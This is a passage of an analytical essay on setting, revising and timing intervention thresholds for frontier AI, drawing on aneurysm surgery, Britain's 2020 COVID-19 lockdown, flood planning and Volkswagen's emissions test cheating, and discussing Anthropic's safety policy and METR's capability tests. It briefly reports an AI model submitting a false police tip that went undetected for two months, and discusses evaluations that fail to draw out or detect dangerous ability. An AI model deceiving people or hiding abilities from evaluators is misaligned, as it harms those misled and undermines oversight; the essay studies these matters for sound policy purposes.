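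A rough calculation shows why doctors wait. At 0.6% a year, the cumulative risk of rupture would take almost ten years to reach 5.8%, the share of patients who died soon after surgery in the British trial. Larger aneurysms rupture more often. *A primer on infrarenal abdominal aortic aneurysms* cites an analysis of 1,514 patients unfit for surgery, in whom the yearly rupture rate was 3.5% for aneurysms of 5.5 to 6.0 cm and 6.3% for those above 7.0 cm. At 3.5% a year, the cumulative risk passes 5.8% in under two years, though this is only an approximation because patients too ill for surgery may not be typical.

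The trials showed that waiting until 5.5 cm is safe, but not that 5.5 cm is the best threshold, because neither tested waiting until 6 cm. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of the Incidence of Rupture, Repair, and Death*, which covers 25,040 patients, suggests that aneurysms of 5.5 to 6.0 cm may also carry a low risk. For some people, the threshold may be too high. Zepf's *Tips from Other Journals* reported that a longer follow-up of the British trial found a modest survival benefit from early surgery, perhaps because more of that group had stopped smoking, though the benefit was absent at 12 years. But women had died of rupture more often than men, and guidelines now recommend repairing women's aneurysms at 5.0 cm. *Ruptured AAA* notes that the evidence for women is weaker because few took part in the trials.

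The meaning of 5.5 cm has also changed. The British trial measured the aneurysm from front to back with ultrasound, while ADAM used cross-sectional CT scans. Doctors now use three-dimensional CT images and measure at right angles to the artery. Kontopodis and colleagues estimate that the British trial's range of 4.0 to 5.5 cm corresponds to about 4.7 to 6.2 cm by the modern method. In one comparison they cite, 70% of patients with an ultrasound reading between 5.0 and 5.5 cm measured more than 5.5 cm on CT. A clinic that switched from ultrasound to CT but kept the 5.5 cm threshold would send many more patients to surgery, even though nobody had decided to lower the threshold.

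Surgeons later learned to repair aneurysms from inside the artery, which carries a lower risk of death from the procedure. The decision rule suggests that a safer intervention should lower the threshold, but researchers tested that idea first. The PIVOTAL trial enrolled 728 patients with aneurysms of 4.0 to 5.0 cm, and CAESAR enrolled 360 with aneurysms of 4.1 to 5.4 cm. Neither found a clear advantage in early repair, and the threshold did not change. So few small aneurysms ruptured under surveillance that even a safer procedure could do little to improve outcomes.

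### Why thresholds for AI blur

AI companies have had more trouble. In its frontier safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic calls each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3 is mainly for models that could help people with modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons.

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that its models had entered a "zone of ambiguity" (Anthropic, 2026). They passed most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such studies finish.

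This is close to the bottom row of the earlier table, where the regulator learns little by waiting and should act on a small probability. Anthropic did so in May 2025, when it switched on its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, according to *responsible scaling policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). Karnofsky, whose 2024 primer had promoted if-then commitments, by then worked at Anthropic and had led the rewrite of its policy.

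The safeguards were affordable, so doubt was enough to justify them. Anthropic had hoped that a crossed threshold would also persuade other companies and governments to act, but doubt was not enough for that. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to expect one threshold to serve both purposes. A regulator could instead set two. Moderate safeguards should start when a developer can no longer show that a model is below the danger level. Measures such as a halt should require positive evidence that the model is above it.

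Thresholds are also vaguely worded. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets its first biological threshold at the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use weapons with catastrophic potential, but gives no figure for how much help is significant. The company says it cannot yet give highly specific details in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a model has reached the threshold. Its AI research threshold has also been hard to define precisely. The 5.5 cm threshold for aneurysm surgery is imprecise too, but surgeons could check it against the aneurysms that ruptured, while AI companies have no such record.

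An unclear threshold leaves room for wishful judgement, especially when the company judging whether a model has crossed it would be hurt by a positive finding. Under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause or slow its work. Karnofsky describes enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards would be strong enough. He does not think the company made unreasonable decisions, but he is not a neutral judge. A company's own assessment deserves less trust when crossing the threshold would have harsher consequences for it.

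### The rewriting of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards were in place. Many readers took this as a promise to pause if necessary. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed the language that implied that promise.

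The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company kept its ASL-3 protections but moved stronger ones, such as security against most state-backed thieves, into its recommendations for the industry. It also promised a public list of nonbinding safety goals, and a report every three to six months on the risks of its models. It still commits to delaying development if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot show that the risk is contained. It also commits to delaying if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and its own are weaker.

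Karnofsky's defence is partly that if Anthropic paused alone, some rivals would see an opportunity, and the public would probably think it was crying wolf, because the evidence of danger was still unclear. He also thinks the old requirements were out of reach. Protecting model weights from the most capable states may be impossible for now, and he saw no plausible way to do it in time without something close to a pause. In his experience, a target motivates a company when it is ambitious but achievable. The ASL-3 goal of making models hard to trick into helping with weapons got many departments to work together, while the later goals produced mostly vague plans and pressure on the risk assessments.

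Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, gave a more qualified defence in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Their first reaction was rather negative, because dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks and gave up a credible way to signal alarm. But the old policy had always contained an escape clause. The 2023 clause applied only in an extreme emergency, and a later one allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones.

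In their view, Anthropic had three choices: pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the escape clause, or drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the third. But they objected that the company sets its own goals and grades its own progress, and said it could have promised more, such as board approval before deploying very capable models.

Critics objected that explaining the change did not release the company from its promise. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credited the company with admitting the change before it needed to break the old rules, but argued that people had relied on those rules and that only statements of intent remained. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, had once told a sceptic that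 the conditions for a pause were very clear. He later replied that he had meant the conditions were clear, not that they would never change. According to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, Chris Painter of METR liked the new openness but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which a series of small justifications could lead the company to accept what it would once have refused.

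The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Habryka also called the old policy unworkable, and Karnofsky agrees that society cannot leave these decisions to companies. The critics have the stronger argument about trust, because outsiders cannot treat a threshold as a trigger if the company it binds can rewrite it before crossing it. Karnofsky's point about competition is serious for a voluntary promise but weaker for a law, which would also bind the company's domestic rivals, though not its foreign ones.

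### Who may change a threshold, and how

Thresholds have to change. Anthropic revised its policy eight times between October 2024 and July 2026, and six of those revisions changed or redefined a capability threshold. Some of the changes look like clear improvements. For example, the company lengthened the interval between full sets of tests from three months to six because the shorter interval left too little time to improve the tests.

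Other changes are harder to judge from outside. In May 2025, the month it switched on the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders in general. It reasoned that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that this was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the safeguards than from theft by an employee. That may be right, but a company that relaxes a standard in the month it has to meet it will struggle to show that convenience played no part.

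Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice. It also publishes a log of changes with reasons, and a regulator should do the same.

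For thresholds set by law, a regulator could use these rules:

| Change | Who decides | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter threshold or stronger response | The regulator | At once, but it lapses after six months unless a review confirms it |
| Looser threshold or weaker response | The regulator, after an independent review and published reasons | After public notice, and only for models that have not yet begun testing |
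| New test or measuring method | The regulator, after running the old and new methods on the same models | Once it has converted the threshold to the new scale |

The first two rows differ because speed matters more for tightening. With the numbers used earlier, a needless intervention loses 1, while a needless delay when the danger is real loses 5 or 40. The six-month limit is there because a mistaken restriction can also do lasting damage, and the aneurysm trials show that an earlier intervention can seem sensible but have no clear benefit. Developers should be able to propose changes in either direction, since they often know the tests best, but they should not approve them.

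Barring changes to the threshold for models already in testing removes the temptation to move it because a particular product is about to cross it. Announcing changes publicly also prevents the kind of suspicion that WHO's unannounced edits caused during the 2009 influenza pandemic.

These rules have to cover the whole trigger, including the safeguards attached to the threshold, because a law that protected only the threshold would have allowed what Anthropic did in Version 3.0. Besides redrawing thresholds, Anthropic kept a capability threshold for the most demanding levels but turned the safeguards attached to it into a recommendation.

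### Standing down

A regime also needs a way to lift a restriction, or companies will have more reason to fight every alarm. The threshold for lifting it should be lower than the threshold for imposing it. Suppose 60% of the cost of an intervention goes on setting it up. Keeping it until the next check would then cost only another 0.4, while restarting it after lifting it would cost the full 1. If $f=0.85$ and waiting reveals the truth, keeping it is worthwhile when $0.4 < p[1 + (0.9-0.85) \times 100]$, which means when $p$ is above about 7%. The regulator would impose the restriction at 17% and lift it below 7%. The gap also prevents a single noisy test from switching the restriction on and off.

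The evidence for lifting a restriction should be at least as good as the evidence used to impose it. New low scores are not enough if the developer has only changed the test. A regulator can also loosen a restriction in stages. In 2024 Anthropic decided that its threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive independently was too low to justify ASL-3 safeguards, but kept it as a checkpoint at which the company would test further and speed up its preparations.

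Sometimes it makes sense to stop monitoring altogether. *Evaluation of outcomes and utility of abdominal aortic aneurysm surveillance* describes a British study of 101 patients aged 85 or over. Of the 29 whose aneurysms were under 4 cm at the start, only one ever reached the threshold for repair. Among all 101 patients, 28 reached it and only eight had the operation. The researchers concluded that the risk of no longer scanning people of that age with small aneurysms was acceptable. The low number of operations suggests a second reason to stop, since a scan is of little use if nobody would act on the result.

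For AI, the second reason will come up when a restricted model's dangerous abilities are already available elsewhere. If anyone can download an equally capable model, restricting the first one prevents little harm, and $e$ falls towards zero. Companies benefit from making this argument, and each could point to the others while the total danger grew. Anthropic's policy requires the board and the trust to explicitly approve a risk report if such comparisons play a major part in a decision to go ahead. A regulator should also check whether the comparison is accurate. If it is, the regulator can lift the restriction on that model but should keep monitoring the danger, because the harm can still happen and other remedies, such as better defences against disease, may still work.

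## How early the trigger must sit and how often to check

A trigger has to fire below the level that the regulator fears, because the danger may keep growing between the choice to intervene and the time the intervention works. The rule for acting now or waiting left out this response delay. How far below that level the trigger must sit depends on how fast the danger grows and how long the response takes.

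### The timing rule

Suppose a dangerous quantity doubles every $d$ months and the response delay is $D$ months. If the quantity stands at $T$ when the trigger fires, it will have grown to $T \times 2^{D/d}$ by the time the response works. To keep it from passing the dangerous level $X$, the regulator needs

$$T \le \frac{X}{2^{D/d}}$$

If a response takes six months and the quantity doubles every four months, it will grow about 2.8-fold during the delay, so the trigger must sit at about 35% of the dangerous level. If the quantity doubles every two months, it will grow eightfold, and the trigger must sit at 12.5%. With a four-month doubling time, a trigger at 80% of the dangerous level leaves the regulator less than six weeks to complete a response that takes six months.

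Only the ratio of $D$ to $d$ matters, so halving the delay helps as much as halving the speed of growth. Regulators can seldom slow the growth without intervening, but they can often shorten the delay. With a two-month doubling time, cutting the delay from six months to two lets regulators raise the trigger from 12.5% of the dangerous level to 50%. A higher trigger also reduces false alarms, since a very low one will fire on many models that pose no danger.

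The regulator will not know $d$ exactly and should plan for the shortest plausible value. If it sets the trigger at 35% of the dangerous level because it expects a four-month doubling time, but the true doubling time is two months, the quantity will reach 2.8 times the dangerous level before the response takes effect.

The formula also needs a measure that can meaningfully double, such as the number of people infected. Most AI test scores can't, but a regulator can still use the same idea by setting the trigger at the score it expects models to reach $D$ months before they reach the dangerous score.

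### The gap between checks

The six months in these examples began when somebody took the reading. If the checks are $g$ months apart, the quantity can pass the trigger the day after a check and go unnoticed for almost $g$ months. The worst-case delay is then $D + g$, which lowers the trigger further:

| Time between checks | Trigger if the quantity doubles every 4 months | Trigger if it doubles every 2 months |
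|---|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring | 35% of the dangerous level | 12.5% |
| 1 month | 30% | 8.8% |
| 3 months | 21% | 4.4% |
| 6 months | 12.5% | 1.6% |

On average the wait is only half the gap, but a regulator guarding against a catastrophe should plan for all of it.

If the trigger is already fixed, the same formula gives the longest safe gap between checks, $g = d\log_2(X/T) - D$. With a trigger at 10% of the dangerous level and a response that takes six months, the gap can be about seven months if the quantity doubles every four months, but only about 20 days if it doubles every two months. With a trigger at half the dangerous level, the gap is negative in both cases, so no schedule of checks is frequent enough, and the regulator has to lower the trigger or respond faster.

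Checks need not be evenly spaced. A model that scores a quarter of the trigger value is two doublings away from it, so with a four-month doubling time the next check could wait up to eight months. If the model scores half the trigger value, the next check could wait only up to four months. A regulator who suspects that the doubling time is two months should halve both figures.

### When capability jumps

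The formula assumes that the quantity passes through every level as it rises. This is roughly true of an epidemic, but AI capability rises in steps as developers train new models. Suppose the trigger is at 35% of the dangerous level and the best current model is at 30%. If its successor is four times as capable on this measure, it will be at 120%. Checking more often would not help, because there would be no model between the trigger and the dangerous level to test.

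A regulator who expects jumps should set the trigger by the size of the next step instead. If a new model could plausibly multiply the quantity by $k$, a developer whose current model is above $X/k$ should have the stronger safeguards working before it trains the next one. With $k = 4$, the trigger is at 25% of $X$. The length of the delay then no longer affects safety, because the developer has to wait for the safeguards. The regulator needs the legal power to make developers wait, and still has to guess $k$. Past steps can inform the guess, but the next one may be larger.

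### Britain in March 2020

COVID-19 severely tested how fast governments could respond, with delays measured in days. Early studies mostly estimated that cases doubled every five to seven days. But Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, found that confirmed cases in Europe had doubled about every three days before governments imposed restrictions, with country estimates ranging from 2.2 to 4.3 days.

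They also found that distancing measures typically took at least nine days to show up in the data. An infected person took about five days to develop symptoms and, in Britain, about five more to reach hospital. From 13 March the government told people with symptoms to isolate at home, and tested them only if they later needed hospital care. Over the next nine days, daily confirmed cases rose about eightfold, as the formula predicts for three doublings.

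The exact speed is uncertain. A modeller's witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) puts the doubling time in mid-March 2020 between 3.7 and 4.2 days. With a doubling time of four days, nine days of growth would be a nearly fivefold increase.

The decisions came in quick succession. Most of the dates below come from *Coronavirus: lessons learned to date*, a 2021 report by two House of Commons committees that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) published as evidence. SAGE was the group of scientists advising the government.

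| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 January | Officials approve a worst-case planning figure of 820,000 deaths |
| 5 March | SAGE supports home isolation within one to two weeks, with protection for older people about two weeks later |
| 9 March | Italy announces a national lockdown |
| 12 March | The prime minister asks anyone with a new cough or a fever to isolate for seven days |
| 13 March | SAGE agrees unanimously that trying to suppress the virus completely would cause a second peak |
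| 14 March | Advisers tell the prime minister that he will have to lock down and that no plan for it exists, by the account of his aide Dominic Cummings |
| 16 March | SAGE advises further distancing as soon as possible, and the government introduces advisory restrictions |
| 23 March | The government announces a lockdown |

Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, told MPs that SAGE changed its advice when its modellers saw that cases were doubling every three days. The data became available only around 16 March, though they described earlier growth. Britain was also testing too few people to see how far the virus had spread. By 13 March it was clear that Britain had several times as many cases as officials had estimated, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*.

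Waiting for scientists to agree added to the delay. In the statement, the modeller complains that the official committees wanted comparable estimates from several independent groups before they would confirm a result. On 11 February, a group at Imperial College London published an estimate of the share of infected people who would die, but the modelling committee did not include such estimates in its consensus statement until after 1 March. Requiring two signals to agree prevents some false alarms, but almost three weeks is a very long time to wait in a fast-growing epidemic.

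Suppose officials were looking at infections about nine days old and needed another seven days to get from SAGE's advice to a lockdown, a total of 16 days. Under the timing rule, the trigger should have been at about 16% of the dangerous level if infections doubled every six days, but at 2.5% if they doubled every three. A planner who trusted the six-day estimate from the early studies would therefore have set it more than six times too high. This calculation is rough, and it overstates the growth in the last week, when people were already following the advisory restrictions.

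Officials can adjust measures as they go only if they see the effect of one step before it is time for the next. They could not do this under SAGE's gradual approach, because cases were doubling every three days and results took nine days to appear. A paper from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine made a reasonable argument for the approach, advising that measures introduced in stages could be adjusted as the epidemic developed and could avoid a larger epidemic later in the year. But the committees called it a "dubious and risky assumption" that anyone could regulate a new virus so precisely.

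Faster measurement can reduce harm without more restrictions. *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* simulated an outbreak in which the government tightened or relaxed restrictions based on the latest case counts. Cutting the delay in those counts from 14 days to two reduced total cases by 80% and the average level of restrictions by 6.7%. The benefit came partly from knowing about each rise sooner and partly from the stronger response that fresher data allowed.

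### What an earlier lockdown would have changed

In November 2025, the official UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the four governments of the United Kingdom had done "too little, too late" and that the lockdown should have begun a week earlier. Starting then would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020, according to *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025). The inquiry also found that earlier advisory restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

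The 23,000 figure came from a model by Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*. They fitted it to data on deaths, hospital admissions, tests and antibodies, then changed the date of the lockdown:

| Start of the lockdown | Estimated deaths in England by 1 July 2020 | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| A week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900 to 38,400 |
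| As it happened | 48,600 | |
| A week later | 132,800 | 91,900 to 180,700 |

Even if the model's assumptions are right, an earlier lockdown might have prevented as few as about 10,000 deaths or as many as about 33,000. Another week's delay would have added about 84,000 deaths, more than twice the top of that range. When the danger is growing exponentially, a regulator who is unsure of the right date should prefer to act early.

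Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation criticised how the inquiry had presented the estimate. In the letter *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, its head, Ed Humpherson, objected that the executive summary overstated the certainty by saying modelling had "established" the number. He also pointed out that the model had started both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier, which Neil Ferguson, one of the modellers, confirmed. The 23,000 figure is therefore an estimate of the effect of both changes, but the inquiry had attributed it to an earlier lockdown alone.

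In *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, the inquiry's secretary, Connah (2026), accepted the first criticism, that "established" was too definitive, and said the inquiry had tightened its checks on statistics in summaries. To the second, he replied that the published paper had not made clear that the voluntary measures moved too. He stood by the finding that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, because it rested on all the evidence and not on one model.

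Other evidence supports the direction of the estimate more than its size. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* used a simpler model that also moved both the voluntary measures and the lockdown. It estimated that acting a week earlier would have prevented about 34,000 deaths by 1 June and cut the time needed in full lockdown from 69 days to 35. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (Wood, Wit and colleagues, 2025), a talk critical of Covid modelling, noted that deaths and intensive-care use had peaked by 10 April, while a graph shown to the prime minister had put the peak under the original plan at around 15 to 20 April. Infections may have started to slow before the lockdown, in which case moving the lockdown alone would have saved fewer lives.

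Knock and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier lockdown could also have left more people without immunity and led to a larger second wave. They thought the government could have avoided the larger wave by bringing forward the autumn restrictions too. The case for acting earlier in March is strong, but 23,000 is a poor estimate of the effect of a single decision.

### Scan intervals for aneurysms

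Doctors have more time with an aneurysm, so they can schedule scans by deciding how much risk to accept between them. The artery could rupture before the next scan, or the aneurysm could pass the 5.5 cm threshold for repair unnoticed.

Low rupture rates among men who are scanned regularly don't show that long gaps between scans are safe. *Safety of Men With Small and Medium Abdominal Aortic Aneurysms Under Surveillance* reports 31 ruptures, 29 of them fatal, among men monitored by the NHS screening programme between 2009 and 2017. Among men with aneurysms of 5.0 to 5.4 cm, the rate was 0.4% a year. At that rate, the risk would take two and a half years to reach 1%. But the rate was low partly because surgeons repaired aneurysms that grew. A man who went that long without a scan might spend much of the time above the repair threshold, where the risk is higher.

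A schedule therefore has to account for growth. RESCAN, an international research collaboration, pooled growth and rupture records from many surveillance studies. For an aneurysm of a given width, the researchers estimated how long a patient could go between scans before the chance of rupture, or of passing 5.5 cm unseen, exceeded a level that doctors might accept. Wider aneurysms grow faster and rupture more often, so the interval shrinks as the aneurysm approaches 5.5 cm. At the risk levels the researchers chose, limiting the chance of passing 5.5 cm unseen required shorter intervals than limiting the chance of rupture. Even so, people with the smallest aneurysms could go several years between scans.

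Doctors still disagree about how often to scan aneurysms. *AAA Revisited* gives recommended intervals of three years for aneurysms of 3.0 to 3.9 cm, one year for 4.0 to 4.9 cm, and three to six months above that. The NHS programme scans more often, every year up to 4.4 cm and every three months from 4.5 to 5.4 cm. Earlier modelling cited in *Discrete Event Simulation for Decision Modeling in Health Care* suggested that longer gaps between scans for the smallest aneurysms would be cost-effective.

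An AI regulator could set its testing schedule in the same way, by stating what chance it accepts of a model passing the trigger undetected. It would need a record of how much scores have risen between tests, including the largest rises. It should also test more often as models approach the trigger, because a fixed six-month schedule tests a model far below the trigger as often as one just under it.

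### Flood defences and construction time

Some remedies take so long to build that construction time determines how early the trigger must be. England's Environment Agency wrote the Thames Estuary 2100 plan to protect London from tidal flooding over this century without relying on a single forecast of sea-level rise. The agency monitors the sea, the condition of the defences and other signs of change. It must choose a successor to the present system decades before that system becomes inadequate, because a major barrier takes that long to plan, approve and build. If the sea rises faster than expected, the agency can bring the decision forward.

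Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues developed a general version of this approach in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013). Planners list the available measures and work out the conditions in which each would stop being good enough. They then map the possible sequences of measures, including which early choices would rule out later ones. The trigger for the next measure has to come early enough to put that measure in place before the current one fails.

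For a quantity that rises steadily, planners can set the trigger by subtracting the rise expected during the response time from the dangerous level, instead of dividing. Suppose a barrier stops being adequate after 100 cm of sea-level rise, the sea is rising by 1 cm a year, and replacing the barrier takes 30 years. Planners have to decide by 70 cm, because the sea will rise another 30 cm before the replacement is ready. If the sea starts rising by 2 cm a year, they have to decide by 40 cm, although neither the barrier nor the dangerous level has changed. If they kept the trigger at 70 cm, the new barrier would be finished 15 years late.

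Each remedy needs its own trigger, because remedies take different amounts of time to put in place. An AI developer may be able to block a category of requests quickly, but it could not build a data centre that can resist foreign intelligence services as quickly. A single trigger for both would be too early for blocking requests or too late for building the data centre.

### How long the response takes for frontier AI

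Nobody has measured the whole response delay for a dangerous AI capability, but there are documented cases for several parts of it.

In the clearest case of slow detection, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website in July 2026, and Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it. The police called the delay "unacceptable" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The tip seems to have done little harm, because the website had marked it as spam, and a more damaging action might have attracted attention sooner. But Anthropic controlled the model, and an outside regulator would usually have less information. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes legal reporting deadlines of one to five days for some of the most serious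 incidents, but such deadlines do not help until somebody notices the incident.

Outsiders who rely on a company's published reports may wait longer to learn of a change. Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months, so a change just after one report could go unreported until the next. The company may learn of the change much earlier from its own tests, and a regulator with access to those tests would avoid most of this delay.

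Confirming whether safeguards are needed has taken even longer. More than nine months after turning on its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic was still unsure whether its models needed them, and newer models had superseded those tested in a laboratory trial the company supported.

The time needed to build safeguards is harder to estimate. Anthropic defined its ASL-3 safeguards in September 2023 and activated them 20 months later. The work probably required less time than that, because no model had yet triggered the safeguards and the company could spread the work out.

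| Part of the delay | Documented case | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting and reporting an incident | False police tip | About 2 months |
| Learning of a change from public reports | Anthropic's risk reports | Up to 3 to 6 months |
| Confirming that a capability is dangerous | Biological risk after May 2025 | Unresolved after 9 months |
| Building safeguards | Anthropic's ASL-3 | Up to 20 months |

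These figures can't simply be added up, because they come from different problems and some of the work can happen at the same time. But they do show which habits a regulator should avoid. Suppose a regulator learns of a change from a report six months later and can act at once with existing safeguards. If the danger doubles every four months, the trigger can be set at 35% of the dangerous level. If the regulator also waits nine months for confirmation, the trigger falls to about 7%. If it then needs a new law that takes two years, the trigger falls to about 0.1% and would probably fire on models that nobody considers dangerous. The four-month doubling time is illustrative, though METR's task-length measure has also been doubling in months rather than years.

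New models arrive faster than this. Anthropic gave selected organisations its Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. The gaps were roughly two and five months. At one release every five months, a regulator with a 15-month delay would finish responding to one model when three newer ones were already in use. A restriction should therefore cover a model's successors automatically, unless the developer shows that they are safer. Testing each model before release would also help, because checks would follow releases instead of a fixed schedule, but it would not be enough by itself, because a company may use a model internally for some time before releasing it.

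A regulator can shorten the delay most by running steps in parallel. Developers can build safeguards while a laboratory trial is under way, and officials can settle their legal powers before there is anything to confirm. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already asks developers to estimate when their models might pass the highest risk tier, so that the authorities can prepare.

For some remedies, even an early trigger is too late. One is protecting model weights from the most capable states, which may be impossible for now and, according to the research organisation RAND, will probably require help from national security agencies. Nobody can estimate $D$ for that remedy, so the formula gives no safe trigger. If a future model would need such protection, governments and developers have to start work on it now, without waiting for a signal.

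## When the measurement misses the danger

A regulator can test on schedule, set the trigger early and still act too late if the test cannot detect the danger. Doctors face a mild version of this problem with prostate biopsies, because they know roughly how much disease a biopsy misses and can plan for it. Car regulators did not know how much their tests missed, and for years they recorded passing results for cars that broke the law.

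### Volkswagen's clean results

In the official US emissions test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2015 passed this test, and the company sold almost 500,000 of them in the United States. Software in each car used the steering, speed and other readings to detect when the car was on the rollers, and ran the pollution controls at full strength only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

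More tests on the rollers would only have produced more passes. The first strong evidence came from the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, which hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars on ordinary roads. The group expected diesels built to the strict American rules to run clean, and was not looking for fraud. The engineers fitted portable instruments to three cars. On the road, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens met the limit on the rollers.

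The results came out in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and that December it began a recall that turned out to fix little. Federal and Californian regulators then refused to approve the company's next diesels until it explained the gap between emissions on the road and in the laboratory. Volkswagen confessed in September 2015. The regulators had not needed to prove fraud before withholding approval, because they could act on the unexplained gap.

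Regulators could have looked sooner. In 1998, several truck engine makers paid to settle US government claims about similar software, but the official test for cars was still done in a laboratory after that.

Volkswagen's engineers meant to cheat. Tests of AI models can mislead a regulator even when everyone involved is honest.

### Tests that the best models have outgrown

METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires experts to attempt most of the tasks, which mainly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR then fits a curve relating the experts' times to the model's success rate.

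The method works only if the model fails some of the tasks, as the newsletter Understanding AI points out. In early 2026, METR began to run short of tasks that the best models failed. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the test could hardly distinguish levels of ability in that range. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR estimated at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55. Only five of its 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. In May, METR added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

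If a regulator had set a trigger at 24 hours, neither model's result could have settled whether to act, because both intervals run from less than half of that to more than twice it. METR thought its tasks could still reveal a model far ahead of the others, but a trigger has to detect ordinary progress from just below the threshold to just above it.

Some of the uncertainty would remain even with enough hard tasks. METR (2026) calculated that fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons (the length of task they complete four times in five) by up to 100%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so a small improvement could carry a model across that whole range. A regulator who set an early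 trigger at five minutes would have had very little warning before models reached 30 minutes.

METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although individual horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. METR may have hired stronger experts for the harder tasks, and the bias this could introduce remains untested. Still, the trend is good enough to predict roughly when a set of tasks will become too easy to measure new models, so a regulator can commission harder ones in advance.

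### METR's November 2026 update

METR extended its tests. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published new results for public models, focusing on skills that matter for AI research. They added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff rated none of the designs as clearly useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

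Long tasks are expensive to build. Suppose evaluators need six months to prepare a new set and want to use it for a year. If horizons double every four months, they will grow about 23-fold in those 18 months. A set begun when models can manage 16-hour tasks would therefore need tasks of about 360 hours, or nine working weeks. To time one such task properly, the evaluators would have to pay several experts for about two months each. They could estimate the times instead, as METR already does for some tasks, but that would make the scale less certain.

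A different problem is that open-ended tasks are hard to score. A computer can check whether a program runs, but a person has to read a research proposal and judge its quality. That takes longer, and two readers may disagree.

Tests can also overstate a model's abilities. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data from inside two companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Work inside a company is messier than a benchmark task, so the figures measure different things. But a regulator who used the benchmark figure to measure real-world research ability could act much too early.

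### Ability that a test does not draw out

A low score may reflect the test set-up rather than the model's ability. Before METR runs its main tests, it connects the model to a scaffold, which is software that lets the model use tools and work in steps. It tries this set-up on practice tasks and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. After the main tests, it checks whether the limit on how much text the model could process was high enough. An evaluator who skipped these steps to save time would get a lower score, which would make the model look safer.

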